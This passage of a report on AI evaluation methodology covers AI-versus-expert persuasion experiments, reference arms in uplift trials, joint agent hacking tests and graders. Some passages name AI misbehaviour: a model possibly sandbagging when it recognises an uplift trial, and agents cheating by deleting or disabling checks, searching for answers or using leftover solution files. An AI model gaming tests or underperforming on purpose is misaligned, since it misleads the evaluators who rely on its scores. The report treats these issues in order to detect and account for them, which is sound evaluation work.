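The biology trials used beginners because the concern is that AI will help beginners. In persuasion, AI could also replace skilled people, so the reference should include them. *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments comparing AI with expert humans, with 18,978 text conversations in total.

In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100. They then chatted with an AI or a human who argued for it, without being told which, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic. The table shows how much the human persuaders raised agreement compared with that control group, and how much more the AI raised it:

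| Human persuaders | Preparation | Human effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 selected online workers | Roughly the top tenth of a tournament with 1,154 entrants | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | A week to prepare; typically about 10,000 earlier conversations | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | About 8 hours of paid research; choice of topics | 8.3 | 4.6 |
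| 43 of these debaters after coaching | 8 more hours with a coaching tool based on the AI | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The last lead comes from the second experiment alone, so it is not exactly comparable with the others. The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters, canvassers and selected workers all competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

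If the study had compared the AI only with ordinary online workers, it would have reported that the AI led by 8.2 points and was about 2.7 times as persuasive as people. Against the debaters, the AI led by 4.6 points and was about 1.6 times as persuasive. Using only the weaker reference would have made the lead look almost twice as large and left open whether skilled people could match the AI. The AI was still more persuasive than both groups, whereas in several of the reruns described earlier, a stronger reference eliminated the claimed advantage.

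The choice of reference also depends on whom the AI would replace. A campaign that already employs canvassers gains about 5.9 points per conversation by switching to AI. An untrained fraudster who writes his own messages might gain more, so the ordinary workers are the better reference for him.

The AI wrote 294 words per message in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. Hackenburg and colleagues also tested a version that wrote about as much as the debaters and took about as long. This version's lead over the coached debaters was 0.0 points, with an interval from −1.7 to +1.6. It made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from about 37, which suggests that the AI's usual lead comes from the amount of information it supplies.

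A real campaign has no reason to slow down its AI, so the unrestricted comparison is the better guide to practical effects. But the rules also slowed the human canvassers, who couldn't paste prepared text or type while waiting for a reply. They might have done better with a file of ready-made answers.

In the fourth experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The 18 canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for this charity for seven years. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence. The 14.7 pence difference is fairly precise (11.3 to 18.1). The AI's effect was about three times the canvassers', but that ratio is imprecise because the canvassers' effect could be anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence.

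Most of the AI's lead was temporary. In a follow-up in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI was still 1.5 points ahead of the human persuaders. The team detected no effect on new donations after about four and a half months.

These experiments compare AI with people but do not measure uplift, because no human persuader had AI help. This matters less for persuasion than for laboratory work, since a campaign can let the AI hold the conversation itself.

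### Reference arms that change

Paskov, Wei and colleagues interviewed 16 researchers for *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (2026), all of whom had run uplift trials or were running them in mid-2025. The researchers reported that people's ordinary resources were becoming hard to define because many everyday tools now include AI. For example, Hong and colleagues had to block AI summaries in search results, and Zhang and colleagues had participants use Google's plain "Web" tab to avoid them.

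Suppose 10% of people succeed at a task with a search engine that has no AI, 16% with an ordinary search engine that shows AI summaries, and 18% with a new model. The model's uplift over the search engine without AI is 8 percentage points, which measures what AI as a whole has added. Its uplift over the ordinary search engine is 2 points, which measures what releasing this model would add. A company deciding on a release may care most about the 2-point uplift.

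If evaluators compare each new model only with the tools already in use, ten successive rises of 2 points add up to 20 points, but no single trial shows a rise of more than 2. One interviewee compared this to a frog in slowly heating water. Keeping an AI-free arm alongside an arm with current tools would reveal the total rise, but it requires more participants.

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial in which people in the reference arm used another AI model, Kimi K3. This design measures what Beam adds beyond a model that people can already get. But each arm had only ten people, of whom eight in one arm and nine in the other scored zero. One person accounted for about 85% of the Kimi arm's total score, so the trial provides very little evidence about the difference between the models.

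People in the reference arm also have to avoid using AI throughout the trial. This is usually harder to ensure than keeping a drug from the control group of a drug trial, because anyone with a phone can use a chatbot. In exit surveys, four of the 76 people in Hong's reference arm reported occasional AI use, and leaving them out did not change the conclusions. Paskov's interviewees suggest restricted laptops, monitoring, and a chance after the trial to admit violations without penalty.

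People also get better at using AI over time, so a trial can underestimate what a model will enable later, even if the model doesn't change. An interviewee from an AI company expected little uplift for a complete novice but thought the same person might succeed after six months of learning to use AI. Researchers can measure participants' experience with AI and report uplift separately for beginners and skilled users, though this leaves fewer people in each group.

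Models may also change during a trial. One interviewee noticed that a model had begun to refuse more requests, although its name had stayed the same. In Hong's trial, GPT-5 became available on day 28 of 39 and Claude Opus 4.1 on day 35. The result therefore averages over a changing set of models, and participants used the newest ones only briefly. Interviewees want developers to guarantee access to a fixed version throughout a trial. A fixed version would not remove every problem, since *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* notes that a model might recognise an uplift trial and sandbag.

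### When a trial adds to a benchmark

Because a trial can take months, the AI models it tests may be out of date by the time the results appear. Vaccaro and colleagues propose predicting a new model's uplift from its benchmark scores, using a regression fitted to earlier trials. Evaluators would then run human trials only as spot checks, or when the prediction crosses a threshold set in advance.

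There are too few comparable trials to fit such a regression well. Paskov's interviewees discussed 16 studies, of which only six were mainly about biology. Even these six may not measure the same thing, because their tasks and reference arms differ.

Evaluators can test whether a benchmark can replace a trial. Before the trial, they would use a stated rule to convert the benchmark score into a predicted success rate for each arm. They would also record a simple rival prediction, such as no uplift or the same uplift as in the last trial. Afterwards, they would compare both predictions with the result. If the benchmark's predictions were accurate over several trials and beat the rival predictions, evaluators could run fewer trials.

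Hong's trial allows a similar check, with predictions from people instead of a benchmark. Subject experts and experienced forecasters had predicted success rates of 12% without AI and 27% with it. Without AI, 5 of 76 people succeeded, which is compatible with the prediction, since five or fewer would succeed about 9% of the time if the true rate were 12%. With AI, 4 of 77 people succeeded, far fewer than predicted. If the true rate were 27%, the probability of four or fewer successes would be roughly one in a million.

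If the forecasters had predicted 12% for both arms, they would have missed the AI arm's result by 7 points instead of 22. But a prediction of no uplift would have been far off in Zhang's study, where accuracy more than tripled. Two studies are too few to show which kind of prediction is more accurate in general.

A trial is most likely to add useful information when the task requires manual skill or judgement about the AI's answers, and when the benchmark's prediction doesn't settle the decision. It also needs enough successes to tell the predictions apart. Hong's trial could barely distinguish a reference rate of 12% from one of 6.6%. Predicting success at cell culture, where more than half of each arm succeeded, would have tested a benchmark better than predicting success at the whole sequence.

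## Joint tests, published reports and standards

A single team ran most of the experiments described so far, with its own software and settings. Other evaluators can use the same reference procedure only if they can set it up themselves and get about the same score. Government institutes have begun to test agents jointly, partly to learn which settings have to match.

### The joint agent tests

*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, January 2026) describes the International Network's third joint exercise. The aim was to learn how to test agents, not to rank models. In the part on hacking, AISI, the EU's AI Office and Australia ran two openly released models, called Model E and Model F, on the 40 challenges of Cybench and 79 tasks from InterCode-CTF. To make their setups consistent, they first ran a common baseline with a temperature of 0.7, ten attempts per task,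 2.5 million tokens per attempt, and tools for running system commands and Python. Each then changed different settings, one at a time. Colleagues in Kenya, Canada and South Korea helped analyse the results.

Most of the changes had little effect. A statistical model fitted to all the runs found no significant effect from changing the prompt or from removing a tool. The choice of test mattered far more. These are average success rates in the prompt experiment:

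| Prompt | Model E, InterCode-CTF | Model F, InterCode-CTF | Model E, Cybench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 67.5% | 56.5% | 10.5% |
| Extra reasoning instructions | 62.0% | 55.6% | 9.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning with a worked example | 62.8% | 50.8% | 10.0% |

The plain prompt did best in every column. The teams had chosen the two new prompts after trying several on Model E, so if this selection had any effect, it should have favoured the new prompts on that model.

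#### Temperature and tools

Raising the temperature from 0.55 to 1.15 lowered Model E's average score on InterCode-CTF by about 39% of its starting value but affected Model F's success rate much less. (The report's list of key findings swaps the two models.) Seah and colleagues suspect that two other settings explain the difference. Model F could choose each token only from the 64 most likely candidates, and then only from the group that together had 95% of the probability. Model E had neither limit. The models therefore sampled tokens differently even at the same temperature, and a protocol that specifies only the temperature would leave this difference unreported.

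Removing a tool hardly changed the scores because the agents found ways around the loss, such as starting Python from the command line. But these workarounds took more tokens. Without the Python tool, Model E used 604 million more tokens on InterCode-CTF and Model F used 372 million more, which is about 0.8 million and 0.5 million per attempt over 790 attempts each. A limit of 2.5 million tokens leaves room for this, but with a limit of 0.5 million, many of these successful attempts might have failed. The tool may therefore be unimportant only when the token limit is large.

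#### The model that ran out of tokens

Doubling Model E's token limit on Cybench to 5 million added almost no successes, even though the model had reached the original limit in about 81% of its failed attempts, which suggested that the limit was too low.

The transcripts suggest why. Model E wrote nearly the same reasoning in two consecutive steps in 55% of its attempts, and made an identical tool call at least three times in a row in 29%. When Model F was stuck, it usually gave up long before the limit, so it reached the limit in only 19% of its failed Cybench attempts. The share of attempts that hit a limit therefore depends on how a model behaves when it fails, and does not show how much a larger budget would help. To find that out, evaluators have to run the model with more tokens.

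AISI's later study, in which scores on hacking tests kept rising at much larger budgets, doesn't contradict this result. Its models were far stronger than Model E, which solved only about one Cybench task in ten. The joint exercise also has no results for Model F on Cybench with 5 million tokens. Seah and colleagues recommend measuring a comparable model's success rate at several limits before choosing one.

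They also found that a single attempt did not reliably show what a model could do. On InterCode-CTF, Model E solved 39 of the 79 tasks in some attempts but not others, and Model F did the same on 45. The uncertainty in the average success rate fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off, so the second five mainly helped to find tasks that a model solves only occasionally.

#### Broken tasks

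A keyword search of failed attempts on InterCode-CTF found signs of a fault in the test environment in 40% of Model F's and 13% of Model E's. In one task, the agent could not download a file that opened normally in a web browser, and both models failed all ten attempts. The instructions for another task named the file "encrypt.txt" instead of "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail.

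These percentages don't show how many failures the faults caused, since an agent that hits an error may still have another way to solve the task. An automated scan flagged failed internet access in almost all of the roughly 40 tasks that the models usually failed, but in very few of the others. Some of these tasks may have been hard only because the agent was offline. Turtayev and colleagues dropped twelve InterCode-CTF tasks whose internet resources had disappeared. But agents may also try the internet more often when they are stuck, in which case the failed connections would result from the difficulty rather than cause it.

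If a team compares a published score from an environment with broken internet access with its own agent's score on a machine with working access, it could mistake the effect of the connection for a better agent design. Evaluators usually find such faults by reading transcripts. The UK AI Security Institute's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes a review of 6,390 transcripts from the institute's own tests and highlights refusals and faulty use of tools. Nobody can read that many by hand for every test, so evaluators increasingly use a language model to scan them, and the model's results need checking too. In the joint exercise, 48% of the *successful* attempts were labelled as containing hallucinations, so the label alone cannot explain why an attempt failed.

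#### Graders that disagree

The other part of the exercise, which Singapore led, tested whether agents would commit fraud or leak private information in English and eight other languages. Two language models, C and D, graded the agents' behaviour, and then people graded it too. The people could consult the models' grades, which may have made the two sets of grades agree more often.

Model C disagreed with the human graders on 10% of the fraud tasks in French and 27% of those in Hindi. Model D disagreed on 14% and 44%. Some difference between languages was to be expected, because Model D's developer claims support only for English. In Farsi, most of Model D's disagreements on fraud tasks came from being too lenient, while a small majority of those on information leaks came from being too strict, so no single correction would fix both.

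A gain measured with one grader may be larger or smaller with another, so comparing two methods that used different graders is unreliable unless people have checked a sample of both sets of grades. A new grader needs the same human check and a comparison with the simpler grader it would replace.

### Memorised answers and cheating

A model may also solve a task because its training data contained the answer or because it found the answer in the test environment. Both raise the score, but how they affect the gain from a new method is less obvious.

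Suppose a model has memorised the answers to 30 of 100 tasks and solves them with any agent. On the other 70, a new agent solves 35 and the reference procedure solves 21. The new agent's lead is 20 percentage points on the unfamiliar tasks but only 14 points on the whole set, so memorised answers hide part of its advantage. The new agent can also gain a false advantage if it can search the web and the reference procedure can't. It may find published solutions to the tasks, and its lead is then weak evidence that it can break into a system nobody has written about.

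Turtayev and colleagues checked for memorised flags by telling an agent to submit them without working on the tasks, and Kassianik and colleagues gave models the questions from a defensive test without the logs needed to answer them. Such tests can detect memorised answers but not memorised methods. A model trained on a dozen explanations of a challenge may fail to reproduce the flag but still identify from memory which program to attack.

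Testing on new tasks avoids both problems. For example, researchers can enter an agent in a live hacking competition, where no solutions have been published and the human teams' results indicate how hard the tasks are. They have to run the reference procedure in the same competition, or at least on the same model before the solutions appear. A reference added later may use a model that has trained on the solutions, giving it an advantage the original agent lacked. A single competition also has few tasks, and it can be hard to give a plain agent and an elaborate one equal time in a live event.

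Another way is to keep the tasks secret. MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* describes a programme that began in July 2026, in which NIST scores models on data their developers cannot see. The first tasks are in quantum science, genomics and public safety. Organisations can submit models or new data sets, and NIST applies the same metrics and scoring to every model.

The NIST centre that tests AI models has also worked with Scale AI on DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions with both harmless and harmful uses. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that Scale's researchers wanted to study how much uplift a novice could get, and that they kept the data from models so that the results could be trusted. They tested about 30 models, which generally answered about half the questions correctly, and the best answered roughly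 67% correctly. Keeping the data secret makes these scores more believable as measures of knowledge, but they don't measure uplift, which would require comparing how people do on similar tasks with and without the models.

#### Scoring a run that cheats

Keeping tasks secret doesn't stop an agent from cheating during the test. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science lists several ways an agent can cheat: searching for the answers online, deleting or disabling the checks that a program fails, and finding solution files left in the environment. It recommends switching off internet access unless a task needs it, isolating the environment carefully, and scanning transcripts for cheating.

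Evaluators then have to decide whether to count the cheating runs they catch as successes, count them as failures, or leave them out. If an agent finds a leftover solution in 8 of 85 tasks, counting those runs as successes rather than failures raises its success rate by more than 9 percentage points. Counting them as failures makes sense if the claim is about solving the intended problem, though it may understate the ability of an agent that could also have solved the tasks honestly. Someone worried about agents that get around restrictions may care about those eight runs most of all. Evaluators have to apply the same rule to the new method and the reference procedure, and they should choose it before they know which of the two cheats more.

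The scoring method can greatly change a time horizon estimate. In June 2026, METR estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon at 11.3 hours under one way of scoring the runs and over 270 hours under another way of scoring the same runs. By contrast, when METR compared its own scaffolds with Claude Code and Codex, it found no significant difference in time horizon.

Time horizons are especially sensitive to scoring because they come from a curve relating an agent's success rate to task length. If the success rate falls slowly as tasks get longer, rescoring a few failures on long tasks as successes can move the 50% point a long way, possibly past the longest task in the test. An evaluator who reports a new method's effect on a time horizon should therefore show that the effect holds under a reasonable change in the scoring rule.

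### What the guidance requires

Several organisations have published advice on testing AI models. Most of it covers how to run a procedure well and what to disclose, with much less on how to choose a reference procedure to compare it with.

AISI comes closest to asking for a good reference. Its checklist for elicitation experiments includes establishing an appropriate baseline, choosing a specific type of analysis, running a pilot study, and avoiding leaks of test data. Researchers must also report negative results so that colleagues don't repeat failed experiments. This matters for comparisons because a technique that failed five times and worked once looks much better if only the success is reported. However, AISI's public summary doesn't define an appropriate baseline or require researchers to tune it as carefully as the new technique. It treats the more intuitive parts of elicitation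 as norms that are still developing.

METR (2024) gave more detailed advice on improving an agent. Evaluators work on a development set, identify the most important causes of failure and address them. What they do about failures in the final test depends on the cause:

- They correct *spurious* failures even in the final test, by counting the run as a success, patching the fault by hand, or repairing it and running the task again.
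- They make a good-faith effort to overcome *real* limits on the development set, but don't correct the failures that remain in the final test.
- They may treat a failure that comes from a poor trade-off as spurious. Otherwise, they address at least the five most important types on the development set and count the rest as real.

These rules are meant to keep evaluators from underestimating a model. In a comparison of two methods, they are fair only if evaluators apply them to both. If a team corrects six spurious failures of its own agent on an 85-task test but not six similar failures of the reference agent, it adds 7 percentage points to the measured gain. The team is also more likely to notice spurious failures in its own agent, since it knows how that agent is supposed to behave.

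#### The International Network's three data sets

The International Network wrote its 2026 document for outside evaluators who use existing automated tests. It recommends using 70–80% of the items for tuning and 20–30% for evaluation, and setting aside a few others, such as 2–5, to explore by hand.

According to the Network, one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation is adjusting a procedure on the items used for the final score. It adds in a footnote that using 70–80% of the items for tuning is a rule of thumb. The absolute size of the exploratory or tuning set is usually what matters, so someone with a very large number of items can use a smaller share.

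The footnote makes a large difference when comparing methods. With 1,000 items, the suggested shares leave 200 to 300 for evaluation. Under the earlier sample-size assumptions, with one attempt per item, a set of that size can reliably detect only gains of at least 10 to 13 points. If 100 items are enough for tuning, the other 900 can reliably detect a gain of about 6 points. With only 85 items, no split works well, and it may be better to tune on tasks from a different benchmark and keep all 85 for evaluation.

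The Network also wants evaluators to record every setting they tried, which ones they discarded, and why they chose the final configuration. It says this helps others judge whether the test was fair to the model. The same log for the reference procedure would help them judge whether the comparison was fair to the reference, but the document doesn't include this recommendation. For baselines, the Network asks evaluators to consider comparing a model with people or other AI systems, depending on the purpose.

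The same model can have different abilities on different hosts, because a company that hosts it may use lower numerical precision, a shorter context or a faulty prompt template. If a new agent and its reference use the same model through different hosts, they may in effect use different models. The Network also suggests using the exploratory set to check that results roughly agree with published ones.

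The document doesn't cover tests of agents or uplift trials, although the Network expects many of the recommendations to apply to agents too. So it doesn't answer the harder questions in the comparisons of hacking agents, such as how to match two scaffolds' budgets.

#### NIST, the European code and STREAM

In January 2026, NIST released an initial public draft of AI 800-2, on automated benchmark tests, and took comments until 31 March. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST describes the draft's practices as voluntary and preliminary, and asks which are established and which are still emerging. The practices cover choosing a benchmark, running it, and analysing and reporting the results. The International Network took three principles from the draft: results should be comparable, test conditions should resemble real use, and costs should be controlled. These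 principles can conflict, because the procedure that best imitates a skilled attacker is often expensive and hard for others to repeat.

NIST then turned to trials with people. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced a separate draft, SP 2400-801, in November 2026, with comments open until 22 February. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", a term that also appears in the NIST centre's new name.)

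According to the International Network, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility (Safety and Security chapter, Appendix 3). A result is internally valid if it has the cause that the evaluators claim. A developer that tunes only its new agent hasn't shown that the agent itself, rather than the tuning, caused a higher score. The requirement could therefore be read as calling for a fair reference whenever a developer relies on such a causal claim, but none of the three terms specifies how to choose or tune one.

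STREAM, a 2025 standard, covers how developers disclose chemical and biological tests in their model reports. Disclosure lets readers see, for example, that the reference procedure had one attempt while the new method had ten. It also lets other researchers build a stronger reference, though it doesn't strengthen the original one.

#### Preregistration

A log records what a team did, but not what it intended. Preregistration means settling a study's aims and methods before collecting the data. The International Network considers it best practice for AI evaluations and describes a fairly demanding version, in which evaluators write, review and approve the experiments and a draft of the report before they get access to the model.

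A team that drafts its report in advance has to decide what it would conclude from each possible result. For a new elicitation method, the draft should specify the reference procedure, how long the team will spend tuning it, the token budgets, the number of attempts, how runs that cheat will be treated, and the smallest gain that would matter. Without such a draft, a team whose agent beats the reference procedure with one attempt but not with ten can honestly report the first result and describe the second as a side issue.

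Evaluators cannot plan everything in advance, because the best elicitation often comes from noticing unexpected failures in transcripts. They can leave this work unrestricted on the tuning set and preregister only the final comparison, after the configurations are fixed.

### What developers compare

Two developers' reports from 2026 show how far current practice is from this. The comparisons described earlier from the reports on Code World Model and Beam are between models, so they don't show whether the same model would have performed better under a different procedure.

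Outsiders often can't tell how a test was run, because published results tend to omit details such as the token budget, as McFadyen and colleagues found. More forms and checklists may not solve this quickly. They take time to fill in, different organisations ask for much the same information in different formats, and evaluators have not widely adopted earlier schemes. Logs that the testing software produces automatically would take less work, but they would help outsiders only if someone published them.

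### A fixed procedure or the best available one

Evaluators who agree on all of this can still disagree about which procedure should produce the published score. Some favour a simple procedure that stays the same for every model, while others favour whichever procedure gets the strongest performance from each model.

One argument for a fixed procedure is that scores are useful mainly in comparison. If an evaluator tests one model with a plain agent and the next with a much better one, nobody can tell how much the models differ. A simple test also costs less and is easier for another laboratory to repeat, and a fixed procedure gives evaluators fewer chances to favour the result they want. NIST's programme with secret data and ARC Prize's Standard harness both follow this approach.

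The case for using the best available procedure is that a score should reflect what attackers could get a model to do. A plain prompt makes models easier to compare, but attackers will not limit themselves to one. AISI wants tests to reach the upper limit of a model's abilities and prioritizes avoiding underestimates. *model evals for dangerous capabilities* advises companies to allow the model many attempts or use a weaker technique, such as choosing the best of several answers, and to consider training it further on similar tasks. On this view, a low score from a standard procedure can be worse than no score, because a company may use it as evidence that its model is safe.

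A fixed procedure can favor some models even though it is the same for all of them. In the joint exercise, Model F tried to call a nonexistent tool in 33% of its attempts, compared with 2% for Model E. Model F usually gave the tool's name as "unknown". This may be a real weakness, or the shared software may have misread Model F's commands. Similarly, CORE-Agent suited Claude Opus 4.1 but held back Opus 4.5. After such a change of model, a fixed procedure measures both what each model can do and how well it fits the procedure.

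The score from the best available procedure depends on how skilled the evaluators are and how long they work, and they can always try something else. Two competent teams can therefore report different "maximum" scores for the same model. Both scores may be too low, and Redwood Research doubts that even fine-tuning always reaches a model's full ability. A company may also put more work into eliciting a rival's dangerous capabilities than its own.

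Some of the disagreement goes away once the purpose of the comparison is clear. The International Network wants the grading to be the same in every comparison, but lets the choice of prompts and settings depend on what the evaluators want to learn. To compare prompts, evaluators should hold the other settings constant. To find out what a model is capable of, they may need to adjust the prompt to the model, since a prompt that works badly for a model shows little about its abilities. Seah and colleagues similarly recommend a quick search for good settings for each model, on a handful of representative tasks, before the full test. With so few tasks, however, the search can easily pick settings that did well by chance.

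Disagreement about priorities remains. Governments and companies often use the same published score to track progress and to decide on safeguards, and evaluators can rarely afford two thorough tests.

### Reporting both

Evaluators could compromise by publishing two scores for each model, one from a fixed simple procedure and one from the best elicitation they can manage. ARC Prize already publishes results from two harnesses. The fixed-procedure score shows the trend across models, and the best-elicitation score is the better guide to how dangerous a model might be.

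Two scores can still be misread. Suppose an evaluator tests an older model in 2025 and a newer one in 2026, and later fills in the missing combinations:

| Model | Fixed simple procedure | Best elicitation of 2025 | Best elicitation of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older | 30% | 45% | 52% |
| Newer | 38% | 57% | 70% |

At the time of each release, the evaluator would have published best-effort scores of 45% for the older model and 70% for the newer one, a rise of 25 points. Part of that rise came from better elicitation. Running the 2026 procedure on the older model adds 7 points, and switching to the newer model then adds 18. If the newer model is first run with the 2025 procedure, the change of model adds 12 points and the better elicitation adds 13. Both calculations are correct, and there is no single way to divide the 25 points, because the 2026 procedure raises the newer model's score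 more than the older model's.

The fixed procedure shows a rise of only 8 points. Improvements in elicitation do not affect this figure, but it probably understates how much more a capable attacker can do with the newer model. To make the full comparison, evaluators need continued access to the older model, which its developer may have withdrawn.

The difference between a model's two scores can include gains from ordinary tuning and a larger budget, so it doesn't isolate the gain from the more elaborate method either. In the example, the best elicitation of 2026 beats the fixed procedure by 32 points on the newer model. If a ReAct agent tuned for as long and given as many tokens as the elaborate method scores 64%, the elaborate method's gain is 6 points, and the other 26 come from tuning and budget. A fixed procedure has to stay unchanged to show a trend, but a good reference procedure has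 to be updated as models improve, so the same score can rarely serve both purposes for long.

An evaluator who only wants to know how dangerous a model is can leave out the tuned reference and publish the other two scores, but someone who claims that a new method is better needs all three. To save money, evaluators can run the fixed procedure on every model and reserve the best elicitation for models that might be near a threshold for safeguards. The fixed procedure can miss a model whose abilities appear only with better elicitation, so evaluators should also occasionally test a low-scoring model thoroughly.

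The two procedures may also need different rules on publication. Evaluators can usually publish the prompts and software of a simple agent so that anyone can repeat the test. A highly tuned procedure for attacking networks or planning work with a pathogen could help people who want to cause harm. Evaluators could publish its budget, number of attempts and tuning effort, but share the procedure itself only with other trusted testers, who could rerun it to check the score.
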